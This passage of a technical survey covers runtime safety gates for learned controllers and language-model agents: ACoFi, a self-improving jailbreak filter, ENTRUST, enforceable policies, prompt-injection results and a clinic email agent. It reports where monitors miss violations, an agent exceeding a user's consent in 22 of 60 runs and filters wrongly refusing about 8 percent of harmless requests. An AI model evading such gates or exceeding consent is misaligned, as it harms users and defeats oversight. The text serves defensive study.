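In one experiment α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05, so a miss lowered a by 0.04 and any other step raised it by 0.01. Suppose the nine recorded overestimates are 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and a is 0.2. The margin is then 0.8. If the next overestimate is 0.9, it counts as a miss, so a falls to 0.16 and the margin rises to 1.0. After enough misses, the margin becomes infinite and the fallback takes over. But if a starts at 0.2 and 81 steps pass without a miss, the margin drops to zero. ACoFi therefore uses recent data to loosen the gate as well as to tighten it.

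Its first test used a simulated car that had to pass two obstacles, guided by overhead images. The ordinary controller did not account for the obstacles. The researchers disturbed the car's speed and steering in ways that were not part of the network's training. The table shows the average number of unsafe steps in runs of about 600 steps.

| Disturbance | No gate | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
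| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The second test was harder, with movable obstacles and more complicated dynamics. In runs of 1,000 steps, unsafe steps fell from 287 without a gate to 140 with a fixed threshold and 20 with ACoFi at its strictest setting. But at that setting the robot reached only 0.8 goals per run, compared with 5.9 without a gate and 1.2 with the fixed threshold.

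"Unsafe" in these results means the network's own safety value was too low. The researchers did not count collisions with obstacles, so the tables show that ACoFi keeps the robot in states the network rates as safe, but not whether those states are actually safe.

Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft because it limits only the average miss rate. In the long run, at most a fraction α of the steps are misses, but the theorem doesn't restrict when they occur. If α starts at 0.2, up to 137 misses are allowed in a run of 600 steps, and they could all come while the robot passes an obstacle. ACoFi only decides when the fallback is probably the better choice, and the researchers say it doesn't certify the fallback itself.

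ACoFi can also fail to register its own errors, because it checks each estimate against a value calculated from the next image with the same network and a learned failure detector. If neither detects a glass door, the estimate stays high from one image to the next and ACoFi records no error until the robot hits the door. If the controller adapts opaquely, a long stretch of easy driving can also loosen the margin to nothing just before the controller tries something new.

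### Language models in the Analyse and Plan steps

A loop can also use a language model to write its new rules. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys 219 papers on generative models that could serve in a MAPE-K loop. It treats the Analyse and Plan steps together because researchers often don't separate them. In the surveyed work, language models choose which software services to call, turn written requirements into formal logic, design rewards for reinforcement learning, and debate a plan with copies of themselves. Diffusion models, better known for generating images, plan the motion of robot arms.

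Most of this work comes from neighbouring fields. Only three of the 5,874 papers in the survey's initial search came from the main conferences on self-adaptive systems. The search ended in June 2024, so the survey provides little evidence of what current models can do.

Li and colleagues found no research that used language models to improve runtime verification directly. The nearest work used them to write the models and proofs that other programs check. In the LEMUR system, for example, a language model proposes facts that should always hold in a program, and an automated reasoner tests them. This is a promising way to produce proved changes, because a poor suggestion only wastes time. A person still needs to check that the requirements were translated correctly from ordinary language, since a correct proof about the wrong requirement does not show that the system is safe.

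Slater (2025), in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, describes a complete loop of this sort, the Self-Improving Safety Framework. It protects a chatbot from prompts that try to obtain harmful answers, and Slater maps its parts onto MAPE-K:

| Step | Component | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and Analyse | Adjudicator (GPT-4o) | Reads each prompt and answer, and withholds harmful answers |
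| Plan | Policy Synthesis Module (GPT-4 Turbo) | Writes a new rule after each harmful answer |
| Execute | Warden | Applies the rules to incoming prompts |
| Knowledge | Adaptive Policy Store | Holds the rules |

The loop learns which prompts to stop earlier. It doesn't learn what counts as harmful, because the Adjudicator's model already encodes that. Some rules match word patterns, and others compare a prompt's meaning with that of an earlier attack.

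Slater ran 520 harmful prompts through the system in each of five trials, starting each trial with no rules. On average, 0.27 percent of the attacks succeeded. The loop wrote about 240 rules per trial, and these stopped 278 of the 520 prompts before they reached the chatbot. In another test, Slater let the loop learn from half the prompts, froze the rules and tested them on the other half. The rules stopped 68.5 percent of the new prompts, the Adjudicator caught nearly all the rest, and one got through.

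The low success rate is mainly due to the Adjudicator. Slater acknowledges that the rate would stay low without the Warden or the rule-writing module. The learning adds speed, because the Warden's check takes 11 to 15 milliseconds and the Adjudicator's takes about a second.

The learned rules also blocked an average of 4.38 percent of harmless prompts. That figure appears to leave out the Adjudicator, which wrongly flagged 8 of 200 harmless exchanges in a separate test. If the rules and the Adjudicator err independently, the system would refuse about 8 percent of harmless requests. One rule stops any prompt in which "hack" comes shortly before "passwords", so it would block a question about how to catch people who hack passwords.

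The learning does little to endanger safety, because most of these rules only tighten the gate and the fallback, a refusal, is always available. But nobody has shown that the gate was sound to begin with. Slater also used the Adjudicator to measure the results, so harmful answers that it failed to recognise may be missing from the success rate. The prompts were all direct requests from one collection, so the tests didn't include long conversations or disguised instructions.

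Slater didn't test attacks on the learning itself, and warns that someone could send prompts designed to make the loop write overly broad rules that block ordinary users. The Adjudicator may also change over time, because it runs on an outside company's model and, as Slater notes, the company can change that model without notice. The gate would then adapt in ways its operators can't inspect.

### ENTRUST and evidence gathered during operation

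If a loop changes its system during operation, the safety case written beforehand goes out of date. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, present a method called ENTRUST that completes the safety case while the system runs. It has five stages before operation and two during it:

1. Engineers model the loop, the managed system and its surroundings, leaving unknown quantities blank.
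2. They verify the model of the loop, for example that it can never get stuck.
3. They write a safety case with gaps for evidence that isn't available yet.
4. They assemble the loop from verified models and reusable software.
5. They deploy the system.
6. The loop fills in the blanks from its observations and chooses a new configuration when necessary.
7. It adds the results of its calculations to the safety case.

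Their main example is an underwater vehicle with three sensors. For every 10 metres, it should take at least 20 accurate measurements and use at most 120 joules on its sensors. Among the configurations that meet both requirements, it should choose the one that best balances energy and speed. In one simulated run, the vehicle was using sensors 2 and 3 at 2.8 metres per second when sensor 3 slowed from four measurements a second to one. Without adaptation, the vehicle would have taken only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres. The loop evaluated 147 combinations of sensors and speed, switched to sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second, and recorded the calculations as evidence.

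The loop must also set the speed to zero if it finds no suitable configuration within 2 seconds. Calinescu and colleagues verified this rule before deployment, and it applies whatever configuration the loop has chosen. In their second example, a currency-trading system, the corresponding rule is to place no order. Both systems therefore have a fixed response for when adaptation fails.

However, the formula verified for the vehicle requires only that a plan with zero speed eventually follow, and it sets no deadline. The researchers assume that the controlled system works correctly, including that the vehicle stops when given such a plan. They also assume that the requirements are right.

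A more general weakness of evidence from operation is that the calculation for each configuration, though rigorous, uses estimates of how components behaved recently. Suppose a learned component was right 99 percent of the time, and the loop estimates its accuracy from the last 1,000 outputs. If an update cuts its accuracy to 50 percent, the estimate after another 100 outputs will still be about 94 percent. The calculation in the safety case would then mostly describe the component as it was before the update. This may be tolerable if a survey vehicle only takes too few measurements for a while, but a gate can't use such evidence to permit a command that might cause a collision.

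### Two loops that react to each other

Two adaptations that are sensible on their own can overcorrect when combined. Suppose a delivery robot should pass pedestrians at a distance of 1 metre. Its learned controller aims for a certain clearance and the supervising loop adds a margin, so the actual distance is the sum of the two. After each pass, the controller and the supervising loop each correct the whole difference between the actual distance and 1 metre.

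| Pass | Controller's clearance | Supervisor's margin | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Either loop alone would have reached 1 metre on the second pass. Together they correct the same error twice, and then each responds to a change that the other helped cause, so every second pedestrian gets 20 centimetres too little space.

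If each loop corrects by one and a half times the error, the swings grow. The distances are 0.8, 1.4, 0.2 and 2.6 metres, and on the fifth pass the robot hits someone. Either loop would settle if it worked alone, because each correction would halve the error.

Smaller corrections help. If each loop corrects a quarter of the difference, the distances are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 metres, and so on towards 1. It also helps if the supervisor adjusts its margin only every tenth pass, by which time the controller has settled. But both remedies depend on how the controller learns, so the supervisor's designer can't rely on them when that is opaque. For example, a controller that corrects 1.8 times the difference still settles on its own, because the error shrinks by a fifth with each pass. With a supervisor that corrects only a quarter of the difference, the error instead grows by 5 percent with each pass.

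### A fixed gate under an adaptive loop

One possible solution is to use the earlier split between a slow outer MAPE-K loop and a small inner gate, and to allow learning only in the outer loop. The outer loop can retrain the controller, change the mission, or tighten the limits on the controller's commands, but it can't make the gate more permissive or alter the fallback.

In the pedestrian example, suppose the inner gate enforces a minimum distance of 0.9 metres and both loops overcorrect by half, as before. When their combined clearance is 0.8, the gate keeps the robot at 0.9. Each loop measures a shortfall of 0.1 and adds 0.15, which raises the combined clearance from 0.8 to 1.1. Both then subtract 0.15, which returns it to 0.8, and the cycle repeats. The robot's distance still alternates between 0.9 and 1.1 metres, but the swings no longer grow.

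The split also makes it much less dangerous to adjust the limit based on estimates. Suppose the engineers verified v² ≤ 1.6d, which allows for brakes at 80 percent of nominal force. If the outer loop wrongly estimates that the brakes are at 110 percent, the limit stays at 1.6d because the outer loop can't raise it. If it correctly estimates that they have worn down to 60 percent, it can tighten the limit to v² ≤ 1.2d and prevent a crash that the inner gate would have allowed. A method like ACoFi could also run in the outer loop, where its threshold could move freely without letting through any command that the inner gate rejects.

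*Towards Better Adaptive Systems by Combining MAPE, Control Theory, and Machine Learning*, the obvious precedent for the layering, divides the work in a simulated cloud service by speed. Conventional controllers adjust computing resources within milliseconds to seconds, while a MAPE loop reconfigures the service over minutes. The controllers report how much capacity they lack, which lets the MAPE loop tell a brief shortage from a lasting one. But the MAPE loop also sets the controllers' targets and limits, which a safety gate couldn't allow, and the paper leaves open how to guarantee any property of the combined system.

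The main objection to a fixed gate is that conditions change. When the brakes wear down to 60 percent, the outer loop helps only if it detects the wear before the car is going too fast to stop. Engineers still have to inspect the brakes or allow for more wear from the start. A fixed gate also keeps any unnecessary restrictions it started with, which were the reason for extending the safe set by proof.

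Designers can relax some of that caution without losing the guarantee, because the gate needs to stay fixed only while the car is moving. The outer loop can record the states in which the gate intervened. Engineers can then run the proofs and repairs overnight, compare the plant model with the day's measurements, and install the new safe set and fallback together while the car is parked. The induction then restarts from a safe state. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement with a controller that keeps learning. The controllers used with the racing and ACoFi gates, and the chatbots used with Slater's, did not change during the tests.

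## Missions and software agents for which no safe set is known

A fixed gate protects people only from the harm that its constraint set describes, which is why the safe-set proof needed its fifth premise. One inequality describes the harm of a car hitting a wall, but it is much harder to write one for a delivery that has to reach its customer, or for an office assistant that sends email on somebody's behalf.

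### What a gate can enforce by blocking

*Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) sets out the classic limit on what a monitor can enforce. A monitor that watches the steps of one run can't predict later steps or know what would have happened in other runs. By blocking steps, it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens, such as "the car never hits the wall." A violation of such a rule occurs at a definite point in the run and can't be repaired later.

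*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves which rules a gate can enforce on language-model agents, which are language models that call other programs, such as an email client or a payment service. The gate decides before each call and must leave every run that obeys the rule unchanged. Under these conditions, it can enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise from its records that the next call would break it.

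Ray's example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money. One rule caps how much it may transfer to any one recipient in a day. The gate keeps a daily total for each recipient and blocks any transfer that would take the total over the cap. If the cap is £100 and the assistant has already transferred £70 to someone that day, the gate allows a further £30 but blocks £31.

The car's induction proof also applies here, and it is easier because a blocked transfer leaves the total unchanged. Refusing is therefore a fallback that works from every state within the cap, so the safe set is the whole constraint set. Withholding a command is not a safe fallback for the car, which would keep rolling towards the wall. The assumption in Ray's model that blocking has no outside effect is reasonable for a payment that nobody urgently needs.

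Blocking actions can't make a task succeed. Ray considers the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The confirmation might always come later, so the rule isn't violated at any particular point in the run. The gate can't reverse a payment, and blocking all payments would also stop those the assistant was going to confirm. A system that could hold each payment until its confirmation was ready could enforce the rule.

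Adding a deadline lets the gate detect a violation but not prevent it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that a mechanism can block from those it can only observe. The gate can block a payment, for example, but can only observe the passage of time.

Fairness raises a different problem, because a single refused loan doesn't show whether the lender is fair. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about a related kind of rule, under which a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free, but the reasons the user is busy must not influence which times it offers. Suppose the user is free on Tuesday and Wednesday, and the assistant offers Tuesday when Monday's engagement is an ordinary meeting but Wednesday when it is a confidential interview. Each offer is acceptable by itself, and only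 a comparison of the two runs shows that the reason affected the offer.

Each run on its own obeys this rule, so a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation. A monitor could block every offer the assistant makes after reading the private details, but that would also block the harmless ones. In the researchers' tests, nine language models approved almost every action when they judged the actions one by one, but flagged the violation when they were shown both runs together. None of the six guardrail systems the researchers surveyed compares runs.

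In a MAPE-K design, such comparisons belong in the slow outer loop, which can collect many runs. That loop can correct an unfair agent later but can't reverse the decisions that provided the evidence. If the agent behaves partly at random, the evidence is also only statistical.

Some actions are harmful because of what they mean. Ray's assistant must not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check exactly whether the recipient is on the list, but a fallible judge, such as another language model, has to decide whether the text contains personal data. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, of which 35 were harmful. When Ray calibrated the judges to miss at most 5 percent of the harmful instructions, every judge blocked all the instructions. When the limit was 10 percent, one judge missed 1 percent of the harmful instructions but blocked 78 percent of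 the harmless ones. Real tool calls come with more context, which might help a judge.

Blocking also changes what an agent does next. Ray ran an agent through 949 test episodes in which attackers had planted instructions in the data it read:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Lighter | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Stricter | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

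The lighter gate's improvement could be due to chance. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, it prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only with the gate in place. Changed proposals don't affect the car's gate, but a fallible judge may approve an unsafe one.

### Keeping a mission possible

A gate can enforce part of the requirement that a task eventually succeeds by rejecting any action that would make success impossible. Suppose a van has fuel for 12 km and must drive 4 km to a pharmacy and then 5 km to a hospital. A 4 km detour through empty streets risks no collision, but it would leave fuel for 8 km with 9 km still to drive. A gate that compares the remaining fuel with the remaining distance can reject the detour. But it can't make the van arrive, because a van that stays parked with its engine off never loses the ability to finish.

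*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) presents a gate of this kind for simulated highway driving. A mission consists of checkpoints the car must visit, a goal, restricted zones and a fuel budget. For each high-level command, the gate predicts the car's movement and mission progress several steps ahead. It accepts the command only if every predicted state is safe and leaves the mission achievable. Otherwise, a fallback keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

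The researchers injected faults into the planner's commands, so that the car skipped checkpoints, entered restricted zones or wasted fuel. They ran each method 108 times.

| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-zone violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Check of the current mission state | 44% | 41% | 29% |
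| Check of predicted mission states | 73% | 59% | 15% |

Simplex detected none of the mission faults because its constraint set didn't cover checkpoints, zones or fuel. Checking only the current mission state detected many faults, but too late to save any missions overall. Looking ahead helped. The predictive gate completed 52 percent of missions when it looked one step ahead, 72 percent with four steps and 73 percent with eight.

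The gate also worked with a learned controller. In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, a neural network that the researchers had not trained for these missions completed 28 percent of them alone and 75 percent with the gate.

These are good improvements, but they aren't a guarantee. Tsai and Hariri examined 30 failed missions and found that the fallback had taken over in all of them. In 9, the gate had detected the fault late or not at all. In 24, the car had also violated driving safety, which the fallback was supposed to protect.

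Staying in lane and slowing down can't recover a missed checkpoint or replace wasted fuel. A fallback for the van would have to drive the remaining route itself, and engineers would have to show it could do this from every state the gate permits. If nobody can build such a fallback, the gate can still reject many bad commands, but the safe-set proof doesn't apply to the mission.

### A governance layer for robots

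Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, apply MAPE-K to agents that plan tasks and carry them out through a robot. The agent doesn't command the motors directly. It requests packaged skills, such as grasping an object, and each package lists its preconditions, required permissions, level of risk and method of reversal. A governance layer with six components handles the requests:

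- **Capability admission** checks whether the agent may use the skill in the current environment.
- **The policy guard** does the Analyse step. It checks the details of the request, and can allow it, modify it, refuse it or refer it to a person.
- **The execution watcher** does the Monitor step by following the skill while it runs.
- **The recovery manager** does the Plan step. After a problem, it can retry the skill, reverse it, stop, or ask a person to take over.
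- **The human override** lets a person approve, interrupt or take control.
- **The audit layer** records requests, decisions and results.

For example, when a robot fetches an object in a room it shares with people, the policy guard lowers the robot's speed and grip force. If someone comes too close, the robot pauses.

Qin and colleagues prove that no request reaches the robot without passing capability admission and the policy guard. But the proof assumes the no-bypass rule, which engineers still have to enforce on the actual machine.

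In simulations with 1,000 trials per method, the governance layer blocked 96.2 percent of unauthorised requests, as did two simpler filters that checked requests only before execution. When the researchers introduced violations while a skill was running, the layer detected 61.3 percent of them and the filters detected none. The robot recovered from 90.7 percent of failures with the layer, compared with 33.4 percent when the agent ran skills directly.

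The detection rate mostly reflects a setting in the simulation. The watcher noticed each violation with a probability the researchers had chosen for the environment (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, averaging 0.6). Qin and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. When they raised the setting from 0 to 1, the detection rate rose from zero to 96.4 percent. The trials therefore provide little evidence of how often real sensors would detect a violation, though they illustrate why checks before execution aren't enough.

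The layer's own responses can also fail. Attempts to reverse a skill succeeded only 53.3 percent of the time, partly because some skills, such as inspecting an area, cannot be reversed. If the layer crashes, all actions halt by default, which the researchers warn may cause failures in time-critical work.

### What a STOP action guarantees

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, consider agents that stay within their permissions but become riskier over time. They propose allowing an action only if

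S ≥ U + SB + RG + ε.

- S estimates how well the action fits the agent's normal behaviour.
- U measures how far the agent's recent behaviour has drifted from a reference period.
- SB measures how unequally the system treats different groups of people.
- RG covers actions that look harmless alone but not as part of a sequence, such as payments that amount to fraud only in combination.
- ε is a safety margin.

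The rule is a design proposal. Marín and Chaudhary conjecture that the three risk terms cover the documented failures of deployed agents, and they report no measured detection rates.

They do prove two narrower results. First, when the checks run in sequence, a later check can block an action that an earlier one allowed, but can never allow one that an earlier check blocked. Second, the component that adjusts the limits always has a permitted move, because it may always choose STOP. They call this second theorem "deliberately weak". Its proof counts every stopped state as acceptable, so it doesn't show that stopping is harmless.

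They also propose a forecast of when an agent will leave its acceptable range. In their worked example, an agent processes 500 loan applications, and its rejection rate for one group rises steadily from 12 to 38 percent while the rate for everyone else stays at 12. After 300 applications, the forecast is that the agent will stay within range for another 1,219, but it would break the fairness limit after another 181. The forecast is so late because it averages fairness with two other measures that are still acceptable.

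Marín and Chaudhary call this overestimate conservative, but overstating the remaining time is dangerous because it can delay intervention. In the example, a separate, simpler check on the gap between the groups has already triggered an intervention at application 300, and that check is the better one to rely on.

### An agent with access to files and email

Suppose a clinic wants to free a Tuesday for staff training. It asks an agent to move 40 appointments to Thursday by editing the calendar file and emailing each patient. The harm to avoid is a patient missing treatment.

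A gate can read part of this system's state exactly, including the calendar and the list of sent emails. But the harm also depends on which patients have read their email, what they understood, and whether they can come on Thursday. The gate can't observe most of this, and no known equation predicts it, so the clinic has no known formula comparable to v² ≤ 2d.

The agent's actions also differ in how easily the system can undo them:

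| Action | Can the system undo it? |
|---|---|
| Edit the calendar | Yes, from a saved copy, if nobody has acted on the new version |
| Delete a file | Yes, if the system keeps deleted files for a while |
| Write a draft email | Yes |
| Send an email | No, and the patient may read a correction too late |

Stopping, the obvious fallback, is safe before the agent has changed anything, because every patient keeps the Tuesday appointment and the clinic postpones its training. But suppose the gate stops the agent after it has moved all 40 appointments to Thursday in the calendar and emailed 15 of the patients. The other 25 will arrive on Tuesday at a closed clinic. If the system restores the old calendar, those 25 will be seen, but the 15 who got the email will arrive on Thursday without appointments.

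At this point, stopping and undoing are both harmful, and the best response is probably to send the remaining emails or have the staff phone the patients. Once all 40 patients have been told, the agent can safely stop again. A chatbot can refuse any question without leaving a task half finished, which is why refusal worked as the fallback in Slater's self-improving framework.

Every email in this example could be accurate and authorised, so a gate that checks each one separately would pass them all. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that runtime monitors guarantee safety for only one step or a short period, and that no current system reliably connects the safety of individual actions with the safety of whole tasks at scale.

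The clinic could redesign the task so that the agent can safely stop at any point. It could reserve a Thursday slot for each patient and keep the patient's Tuesday appointment until they confirm the change. If the agent stops halfway, the clinic can still see everyone, though it may have to cancel the training.

Another option borrows the stored plan from Black-Box Simplex. Before the first email goes out, a trusted program stores all 40 messages, checks that the date in each matches the new calendar, and confirms that it can send them without the agent. If the agent fails after 15 emails, the trusted program sends the other 25. This works only if the mail server stays up, and it doesn't check whether Thursday suits the patients.

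### Caps, permissions and reversible transactions

Narrow guarantees are still possible for software agents when the gate can read the relevant facts from a trusted record and when refusing an action does no harm.

A spending cap is the clearest case, but it has to match the loss that people care about. A cap of £100 per recipient still lets an agent send £5,000 in total by paying 50 recipients, so the owner also needs a cap on the total. Ray shows that for a class of simple rules, including spending caps and bans on sending anything after the user revokes access, software can determine in advance whether a rule could ever block anything. For some more expressive rule languages, no program can answer that question in every case.

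Permissions can limit whom an agent affects. The clinic's gate could check each email recipient exactly against Tuesday's list of 40 patients and block messages to anyone else, but this wouldn't ensure that the messages are correct.

Some permissions cover a combination of actions. For example, a patient may have agreed to share a few details but not a full record. Pandey and colleagues tested a live agent that exceeded a user's overall consent in 22 of 60 runs, although it had permission for each step. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's request made no measurable difference, while one that tracked how the actions combined eliminated the violations. Unlike the scheduling assistant's leak, this violation is visible within a single run, so a gate that keeps a sufficient record of earlier actions can prevent it.

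With a reversible transaction, the agent edits a copy of the calendar. A trusted program checks that every patient has exactly one appointment and that no two patients share a slot, then replaces the original in one step. Until that step, the system can discard the copy without affecting the original. The guarantee covers only what is inside the system, so the agent should send the emails after the new calendar is in place.

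All these guarantees depend on the no-bypass rule. The agent must not have its own login to the bank, the mail server or the original calendar, and it must not be able to edit the gate's running totals or lists.
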